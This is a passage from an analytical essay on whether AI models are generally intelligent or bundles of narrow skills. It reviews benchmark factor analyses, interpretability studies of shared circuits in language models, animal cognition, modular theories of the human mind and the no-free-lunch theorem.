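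Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed the factor over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis therefore uses 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks:

- MMLU, a test of general knowledge
- GSM8K, primary-school arithmetic problems
- MATH, competition mathematics
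- HumanEval, short programming tasks
- GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions

The first component accounted for 90% of the variance and the second for 7%. Much of this could reflect progress, because later models are better at everything than early ones. Krakauer therefore worked out how each benchmark's scores rose with release date and kept only the amount by which each model beat or missed the trend. All ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71. He also analysed two shorter periods separately.

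| Models | Number of models | Variance from the first component |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Krakauer argues that the factor was strongest when every company was building larger models in much the same way, and weakened as they began to specialise. A further fall to 64% after September 2024 is based on only four models and four benchmarks. He also checked for a second factor by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation. The second component was no bigger than chance could easily produce in any of the analyses large enough for this test.

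Seven models per period is very few, and the decline may also have another cause. Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 in a group of low ability but only 0.47 in a group of normal ability. The psychologist Arthur Jensen later argued that more able groups tend to have less varied scores, which leaves less for a general factor to explain. The same may have happened with language models. Their average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% in the first period to 80% in the second, and scores near the top of a test have less room to differ.

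Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself would produce most of this. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to about zero, and five quantities that add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of −0.25. The negative correlations are therefore weak evidence for Krakauer's interpretation that models gain some skills at the expense of others. The two pairs that stayed clearly positive, MATH with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval, are more informative. Models seem to differ somewhat in whether they are better at hard reasoning or at routine work.

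### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

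A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. A computer chooses all the values together to fit the known scores as closely as possible. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models link their benchmarks.

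Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The capability values also closely tracked METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete.

The formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's abilities, so the index can't be independent evidence of a common factor. Ho and colleagues say that a single number doesn't fully capture those abilities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

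Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests the assumption with a principal component analysis of nearly the same data. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. A second component was barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Models tended to score high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all versions of Claude.

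| Source | Systems | Tests | Variance from the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-Orallo | 23 game-playing programs | 245 game levels | 22% |
| Epoch AI | Language models | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 language models | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 language models | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
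| Krakauer | 19 language models | 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% without the time trend |

The studies used different methods, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

### Why models' scores rise together

Size is an obvious explanation for the common factor, because larger models with more training tend to do better at almost everything, just as Muehlhauser's bundle does on a faster computer. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, but warns that computing power and release date raise such correlations. Release date matters because any sensible test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. Krakauer's adjustment for release date doesn't remove the effect of size, because companies often release large and small models in the same month.

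Most language models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A company that collects more text, or filters out more of the low-quality text, is likely to improve its model in many subjects at once. This could happen even if the model learned each subject separately.

Developers also work on many benchmarks at once. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

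A bundle of solvers that engineers improved one by one each year would belong in the contingent world. Epoch AI sees the Claude models' weakness in mathematics as slight evidence for that world, and companies' spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence. But early language models outperformed many specialised language programs after training on fairly unselected text, which is easier to explain in the deep world.

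The choice of tests also affects the size of the common factor. Hernández-Orallo tested 400 randomly generated programs in tiny artificial worlds, each a row of 0s and 1s. The programs earned rewards for being surrounded by 1s, so any program that wrote a lot of 1s did well in most worlds, and one factor accounted for 16% of the variance. When he rewarded 0s instead in half of the worlds and let the programs see their rewards, the factor's share fell to 1%. Language benchmarks could have a similar bias, since nearly all of them require a model to understand written instructions and answer in the expected format.

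The number of factors also changes with the tests. In a 2023 study of language models, Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to a lack of diversity in the tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to the index and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. A single scale of difficulty therefore cannot fit both groups, and the factor in language models may differ from the one Spearman found in schoolboys.

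Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not trained for and checking whether the results still follow the general factor. That would be much better evidence than another familiar benchmark, but outsiders rarely know what a model has trained on. The test also has to be easy enough for models to get different scores. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, even the leading models did so badly that scores barely differed.

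A common factor is weak evidence about whether a system is a bundle, because bundles that differed in hardware, or in how much their makers spent, would also show one.

### General intelligence in animals

Biologists face a similar question about animals. A crow that hides food, uses tools and recognises individual people might have one general ability or several specialised adaptations that evolved separately.

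Some abilities are clearly specialised. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, survives the winter on thousands of seeds it has buried. In 1995 Deborah Olson and colleagues compared it with three related species and found that it was better at remembering locations but not colours. Testing an animal or a chess program on tasks outside its specialty is a good way to find out whether its skill is narrow.

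Researchers look for evidence of general ability in a common factor behind the scores of individuals of one species. In a 2003 study that Krakauer cites, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks designed to require different senses, movements and motives. If all the tasks had been visual, a mouse with poor eyesight would have done badly on every one. Scores on all the tasks were positively correlated, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance. The results for chimpanzees are less clear. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 15 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children, and found separate factors in both groups rather than a single general one.

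Other researchers compare whole species. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted reports of tool use, deception, new behaviours and learning from others in 62 kinds of primate. Species with many reports in one category tended to have many in the others, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each species had been studied. The species that ranked highest overall also tended to have larger brains. This could mean that general intelligence evolved in primates, but a larger brain might instead improve many specialised adaptations at once, as a faster computer speeds up every program it runs.

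In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart and colleagues concluded that the evidence from rodents and primates is consistent with general intelligence. However, they argued that researchers need to validate a common factor with other tests before treating it as general intelligence.

In 2010 Kenneth Light and colleagues trained mice in mazes that put heavy demands on working memory, and the mice then did better across a set of different learning tasks. This suggests, more directly than a correlation could, that working memory is one cause of the common factor in mice. But working memory could also be a resource that many specialised skills share, as programs share a computer's memory, so the experiment doesn't fully rule out a collection of narrow skills.

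## Shared mechanisms or separate tricks

Researchers can examine an artificial neural network much more easily than a mouse's brain. They can record every number the network computes, change any of them and run the same input again. When a system's scores could come from either general ability or a bundle of separate tricks, its internal workings might show which it has.

A general system uses the same mechanisms for many tasks, while a bundle of separate tricks has a different mechanism for each. Damaging a shared mechanism should therefore harm tasks that look unrelated, whereas damaging the part of a bundle that does sums should leave translation unaffected. An intermediate result copied from one task into another should still make sense in a general system but produce nonsense in a bundle.

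Researchers test these predictions mainly by ablation and patching. Ablation means switching off part of a network, for example by setting its activity to zero, and seeing which tasks the network then does worse on. Patching means copying one part's activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and seeing how the answer changes. The parts that matter for a task are called its "circuit".

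### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Some of the clearest evidence of reuse comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, produced its answers.

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each serves many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore used a method Anthropic explains in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement model that imitates part of the original with 30 million "features", many of which are active only for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the answer, then checked the trace by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

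In one prompt, researchers asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace suggested that Haiku first identified Texas and then its capital, Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento.

They also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the right language each time. Haiku would not behave this way if it used a separate program for each language.

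To add 36 and 59, Haiku follows two paths at once. One estimates the sum as near 92, and the other computes its last digit, 5, which together give 95. The second path uses a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it was active just before the end time of an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In a list of academic references, it helped Haiku predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

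Nobody programmed Haiku to use addition for references, but its training text probably contained many references and tables like these. A shared mechanism also does not by itself show generality, since separate programs in a bundle can share a subroutine. Finding the same feature in a kind of task missing from the training data would be stronger evidence.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and it doesn't explain attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words. In the "small" example, an important step ran through attention, so the trace missed it. The examples show that Haiku reuses machinery in some cases, but not how often.

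### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study seems to point the other way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models learn a general procedure for arithmetic or memorise the answers. They examined four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, on two-number problems such as 226 − 68.

They concluded that the models did neither. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers did most of the computation for each operation, and the researchers could classify 91% of these neurons as implementing simple rules of thumb. One neuron, for example, is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range slightly more likely.

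Several weak rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron favours answers between 150 and 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three.

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were unique to it. Even basic arithmetic therefore looks a little like a collection of separate tricks.

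However, the rules are much more general than stored answers. About half a million pairs of whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, so 3,200 neurons could not cover them all by storing one sum each. The researchers also chose the categories of rule themselves. Their models read a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

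Haiku also adds with rules of thumb, but it uses the same ones in tables and references. A model can therefore lack a single neat procedure for addition and still add the same way wherever addition is useful. Nikankin and colleagues tested only plain sums, so they could not tell whether their models did this.

### The same sums in other forms

Several groups tested this in 2026. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as plain sums, Python code and word problems. A small set of rule-of-thumb neurons was important in all three forms. When a model solved a problem in one form but not in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may have included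 the answer, so the result shows only that the forms share a final stage.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B reuses one mechanism across tasks that could easily have had separate ones. To find the month six months after August, the model uses ordinary addition rather than counting round a circle of twelve. It adds 6 to 8, the number for August, and converts the result, 14, to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

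Patching supported this account. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. They also took questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, and copied the activity into a plain sum. In 63% of these cases, the model then gave the correct total (30 in this example). It had added correctly but failed to convert 30 to June, so a model can answer wrongly even when part of its mechanism works.

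Reuse is much less reliable when numbers appear as words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 2,000 problems written in digits and in three languages. The overlap in the table is the number of units that two circuits share, divided by the number that are in at least one of them.

| Form of the problem | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
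|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that about a quarter of the units in each circuit also belong to the other. Models with more overlap between their digits and English circuits were better at the English problems, with a correlation of 0.75. When a model hardly used its digits circuit on a problem in words, it almost always got the answer wrong. When it did use the circuit, it was more likely to be right but still often failed.

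A person who can work out 44 + 22 can also work out "forty-four plus twenty-two", so these models' arithmetic was surprisingly narrow. But they were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run the same experiments on the leading models of late 2026, because their developers keep the parameters private.

### Planets without Newton's law

Orbits are a useful test because physicists already know the general mechanism behind them. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had discovered that each one follows an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity:

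F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its star, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to tides and falling apples, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

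The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict forces instead of positions. A model that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples, but this one did badly after seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. In five random samples they got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to:

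cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

According to this formula, doubling a planet's distance from its star would not change the force, whereas the true force would fall to a quarter. A much simpler method, given the true masses, positions and velocities, recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a search for a formula that fits poor predictions will find one, and may well find a different one each time. The formulas are better evidence that the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could use for a new task.

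The researchers found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Their models almost always predicted legal moves, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often produced an incorrect board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models seemed to have learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

All these models had trained on a single kind of data, so their failures are weaker evidence about models with broad training. In an extra test, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets and ten true forces for each solar system, without explaining that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions for the remaining forces were poor, although the models' training text must have covered Newton's law many times. Those models are now more than a year old, and the test included only five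 solar systems.

Part of the original failure may have come from how the researchers presented the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that the earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so its model had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. They used continuous coordinates instead and varied how many earlier positions the model could see. With 100 positions, the model's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly, while with two positions the reverse was true.

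The model with access to 100 positions made better predictions, even though its method was closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. Fitting an ellipse is also a shared mechanism, since the same method works for every orbit, but it applies to a narrower range of tasks. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model that computes forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but encoding the force almost perfectly doesn't by itself show that a model could use it for a new task.

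### Judging by behaviour or by mechanism

Some researchers would say that a system's internal workings are irrelevant to whether it is an AGI. Morris and colleagues, for example, define their levels of AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. People also judge one another's intelligence without examining anyone's brain.

This seems right as a point about definitions. If a system could handle every new task that people can, it would be odd to call it narrow because it used separate machinery for each one. People who share Block's intuition can cite his lookup-table machine as a counterexample, but nobody could build it.

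A system's mechanisms can still be useful evidence, because nobody can observe everything the system can do. De Varda and colleagues argue that many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, and that no benchmark can include every variation of a problem. Two systems with the same score may therefore differ on untested problems, and examining their mechanisms could help predict how.

So far this help has been modest. In Llama 3.1 8B, use of the digits circuit accounted for 11.0% of the variation in whether the model got the English problems right. The model's uncertainty about its answer, which researchers can calculate from its output probabilities without looking at any circuit, accounted for 11.9%. For the Spanish problems, uncertainty accounted for 20.4% and circuit use for 5.3%. Circuit use did add some information in all three languages.

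Vafa and colleagues studied how their models adapted to new tasks, partly because internal mechanisms are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. This method still tests only behaviour, but it revealed a weakness that was not visible in the models' nearly perfect orbit predictions. A test on new tasks is probably more useful than a partial map of a system's circuits for deciding whether the system is a bundle of separate tricks, at least until the maps improve.

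### How much reuse is enough

Even with a complete map, we might not be able to sort systems into two groups. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the circuits for six tasks, from addition to science questions, in five models. They divided each model first into 234 to 1,188 large components, depending on the model, and then into hundreds of thousands of single neurons. The last column has two figures because they used two standard methods of finding circuits.

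| Size of the parts | Overlap between tasks | Extra loss of accuracy from switching off a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Large components | Substantial, even for unrelated tasks | 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points |
| Single neurons | Almost none for most pairs of tasks | 29.4 or 26.8 percentage points |

Neither the result for large components nor the result for single neurons is good evidence of whether the models are general or bundles of separate skills. The large components make the models look general, but every task may depend on some of them in the way that every program depends on a computer's power supply. Single neurons varied so much even within a task that, if such differences meant separate skills, addition alone would count as many. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example.

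The choice of method also had a surprisingly large effect. For the large components, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks.

Other studies also found partial reuse within a single task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two prompt styles for the same task shared 73% of the relevant attention heads. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes variants of one task that relied on different mechanisms, so neither variant's circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other.

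Circuits can also do interchangeable work while sharing few neurons. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports very little overlap between a Qwen model's circuits for seven kinds of cyclic task, such as counting forward through the days of the week. The researchers also switched off one task's circuit while the model answered a question from another task, then patched in activity that the circuit had produced on a question from its own task. The model recovered much better when both questions required counting forward by the same number of steps.

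A system can use separate circuits for different tasks without being narrow. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) found that five models used similar circuits for sums in digits and in words, but largely different ones for grammar and word meanings. People seem to have a similar division. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues reported that patients with severely impaired grammar could still do arithmetic with several nested steps.

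A single answer can involve both reuse and a shortcut. When Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, it used the two-step route through Texas alongside a more direct one. Anyone classifying Haiku by its mechanisms would have to decide how much of its work must go through shared steps, and measuring the circuits more precisely would not settle that.

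## The view that there is no line to draw

Perhaps no measurement could distinguish a general system from a large bundle, because the two may differ only in size. This possibility is the most direct challenge to the premise that a bundle is narrow.

Every known general system has narrow parts. A single human neuron can't play chess or follow a recipe, and a single parameter in a language model can't perform any task. If narrow parts made the whole narrow, people would be narrow too. A defender of the premise therefore has to name something about how the parts work together that a bundle lacks, and a builder could then try to add that to the bundle.

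Some researchers accept that generality is just breadth, and therefore that a broad enough bundle would be general. Others argue that nothing is general, not even people.

### Generality as average performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop testing AI models for intelligence and measure their generality instead. They define generality much as Majumdar does, as a model's expected score on tasks drawn from some distribution, Q. The definition doesn't include how the model gets its scores.

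Dhar and colleagues illustrate their argument with three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One maximises the robot's average score across all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and her robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" behind all three, but finds that the sports make incompatible demands. They conclude that an engineer can aim for generality without a fixed list of tasks and without assuming that intelligence is a real property.

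The example doesn't quite support this. The first engineer also has a fixed list, which includes polo. Dhar and colleagues write that her robot learns something that transfers flexibly between the sports, but the definition doesn't require that. A robot with three separate controllers and a switch would do just as well. If a shared controller scores 0.8 in each sport and the separate ones score 0.9, the robot with the switch is more general by this definition, even if only the shared controller would be any use at tennis.

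Dhar and colleagues could reply that Q may contain infinitely many tasks, which three controllers could not cover. That would reveal the limits of a small bundle, but a bundle that covered most of the distribution would still get a high average.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that a sound evaluation must consider how success changes with difficulty as well as the average, because two models can have the same average even if one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest ones. For this they use the 2021 generality measure, which gives the maximum score to a bundle without gaps. The paper therefore has two measures of generality, and a bundle can do well on both.

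This is a problem only for someone who wants to exclude bundles. Dhar and colleagues describe narrow systems as often brittle and hard to maintain, but someone who thinks generality is just breadth can accept that a reliable bundle is general.

They argue against intelligence tests partly by comparing scores. Models that did better on ARC-AGI did not always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on tests of science questions, programming and extracting names from text. This is a good reason not to treat one test as a measure of everything. But if scores on different tests don't rise together, their average is also less informative. Epoch AI's results suggest that scores often do rise together. Dhar and colleagues, like Thomson, think such correlations could arise because the tests make overlapping demands, without any general intelligence.

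The most useful part of the proposal may be its emphasis on sampling many tasks. Dhar and colleagues argue that the error in an estimate of a model's average falls with the square root of the number of tasks times the number of questions per task. This overstates the benefit of adding questions. Suppose a model's true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3. A test with 25 random tasks then has a standard error of at least 0.06, however many questions each task includes, and only adding tasks can lower that minimum.

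Random sampling is also a good way to find gaps. If a bundle covers 70% of a distribution, the chance that it covers all of 25 random tasks from that distribution is about 1 in 7,500.

### General capability from many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes in detail how a general system could consist of specialised ones. He imagines a large collection of AI services, such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design, each of which can call on narrower services. He is arguing against the assumption that advanced AI must be a single mind.

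Drexler pictures a space in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers an area, like a tile on a floor. The system converts a request into a list of numbers that gives its position, then finds the nearest service. The online retailer Alibaba already used a similar method to match customers with products from among billions.

If no existing model covers a request, a slower service trains a new model for it. If no known kind of model would work, an even slower and more expensive service does the research needed to design a new kind.

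Drexler's collection of services is very different from a fixed bundle because it builds its own new services. If a narrow system is one that people must rework when the task changes, this one isn't narrow. Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and no single program needs to have all of that ability.

Drexler argues that a system can be general even if most of its parts never learn anything. If this seems odd, he says, it is because we are used to dealing with people, who have to learn a skill themselves before they can use it. In AI, one system can learn from the combined experience of thousands of others and pass on the result as a download. He also points out that a company can do far more than any of its employees, because chemists, accountants and engineers don't need to learn one another's jobs.

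A critic could say that the service that develops new services is the general system, and the others are just its tools. Drexler expects that service to consist of narrower ones too, which would separately choose designs, select training methods and test the results. But something still has to work out what an unfamiliar problem requires, so this is the selector problem again. The comparison with a company doesn't solve it, because the employees who decide what it should do next are people.

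Drexler also expected specialisation to last. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, argues that he had neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The language models of 2026 strengthen this criticism, since one model can help with chemistry, accounting and engineering.

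*Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* revisits the theory in light of these models and still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. This view is compatible with broad models, because one such model can provide many services. However, a system built this way is no longer an example of generality from narrow parts. Even the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were all generalists.

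### Whether the human mind is a bundle

People are the usual example of general intelligence. If the human mind is itself a bundle of specialized abilities, then either such a bundle can be general or people don't have general intelligence.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defended a theory of this kind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as made up of many simple processes, which he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, one agent finds a block, another grasps it and another puts it in place, and none of them could build a tower alone. Minsky thought intelligence came from the variety of these agents and how they are organised, not from any single principle.

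The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss army knife. Our ancestors had to choose food, avoid predators and find partners, and a method that works for one of these problems is little help with another. Cosmides and Tooby argued that evolution would therefore have produced many specialised mechanisms, and that a completely general learner would have had too many possibilities to consider.

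Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, but most people get it wrong.

The puzzle becomes much easier if the rule is that beer drinkers must be over 19 and the cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16. In a 1982 study by Richard Griggs and James Cox, about three-quarters of the students solved a version like this, and almost none solved the abstract one. If reasoning were a single general ability, two puzzles with the same logic should be about equally hard. Cosmides explained such results by proposing that people have a specialised mechanism for detecting cheats.

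Other psychologists have explained the results without a cheat detector. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak suggested in 1985 that people learn general rules for reasoning about permission, which also apply where nobody is cheating. The wording could also matter, since the everyday version makes it clearer what would break the rule.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a deeper objection. He had argued in 1983 that vision and language depend on specialised modules, but he did not think the whole mind could work this way. A cheat detector is useful only once something has recognised that a situation involves an agreement people could break, and Fodor argued that this recognition needs a less specialised mechanism. In 2005 the anthropologist Clark Barrett replied that modules could work like enzymes, which float in a mixture of chemicals and react only with those that fit, so no central selector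 would be needed. It is hard to see how this would work for situations that fit no module.

Brain research suggests that the brain has a mixture of specialised and shared parts. The neuroscientist John Duncan and others have found regions of the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of demanding task. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues reported that among 80 patients with brain damage, those with more damage in these regions had lost more of their ability to solve new problems. Damage elsewhere did not have this effect. That looks more like a shared mechanism than a collection of separate tools, but the mechanism can't do much without vision, memory and language.

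In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but the same rapid changes in their minds make them poor at long-term planning. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could be best at everything, but a weaker reason to deny that people are general, because the same person can be a flexible child and later an adult who plans.

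Even if the mind is entirely modular, it isn't limited to a fixed list of tasks. People read, fly planes and write software, though evolution didn't prepare them for any of these. A modular theory has to explain how modules that evolved for other tasks combine to produce these skills. If it can, then the mind is a general system made of narrow parts, and the premise that every bundle of narrow modules is narrow is false.

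### The no-free-lunch theorem

The claim that nothing is general often rests on a mathematical result. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. They called their results no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning.

Suppose a program learns whether two mushrooms are poisonous and has to predict whether a third one is. There are eight possible combinations of safe and poisonous mushrooms. Whatever the program learns about the first two, two combinations remain, and the third mushroom is safe in one and poisonous in the other. Any method of prediction is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases. Predicting that similar mushrooms are alike works no better than predicting that they differ.

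The theorem assumes that every combination of answers is equally likely. With 100 mushrooms there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and nearly all of them have no pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 has a description even 11 bits shorter than a plain list of the 100 answers. A learner that looks for patterns will fail on almost all of these combinations, as will any other learner.

The real world is more regular than that. Mushrooms of the same species usually contain the same poisons, and the laws of physics don't change from one day to the next. Chollet made this point in 2019, and Yampolskiy quotes it at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021). Yampolskiy also cites research by the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues suggesting that neural networks work well partly because the laws of physics tend to produce simple patterns. So although the theorem rules out a system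 that does better than guessing on average over every conceivable problem, it allows for one that can learn nearly anything worth learning in our universe.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that true generality is impossible, and restate it in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost none. But this assumes that work on one task doesn't help with the others. Learning to read, for example, helps a person with many different books.

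Yampolskiy is wrong to claim that a machine could escape the no free lunch theorem by choosing among many algorithms. A set of algorithms with a rule for choosing between them is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too. In the mushroom example, it would also be right in four cases out of eight.

### Whether people are general

Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so an AGI would have the abilities of every possible narrow AI. He thinks people fail this test. Narrow programs can estimate what someone looks like from their voice, work out a password from the sound of typing, and tell from a photograph of the back of the eye whether a person smokes, and he doubts that any unaided person could learn to do these things.

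He also repeats an example from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun argues that if a surgeon connected them in a random order, even a baby would never learn to see as well as other people do, because the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. The networks that Kirsch and colleagues trained on scrambled digits could do a very small version of this task, learning from scrambled input.

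These examples show that people can't learn everything, and no computer program could meet Yampolskiy's standard either. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can construct a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts. The program can never learn this sequence, but a second program can predict it perfectly by running a copy of the first and reversing its answers. Shane Legg proved a result of this kind in 2006. A definition of AGI that excludes every possible program doesn't help much in deciding which ones are general.

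Yampolskiy's definition also comes close to equating generality with a large collection of narrow programs. He suggests that an agent combining the programs of 2020 would outperform any individual person on average across all problem domains. But such an agent would not necessarily learn anything new, even though his definition of generality is about learning.

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, reach a similar conclusion about people with a different argument. They say that researchers define generality by what people can do and then present people as the perfect example. Walking and recognising faces seem easy to us because our survival depended on them, while chess seems hard because our survival didn't depend on it. Even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is weak compared with a cheap chess program. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive what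 we are missing.

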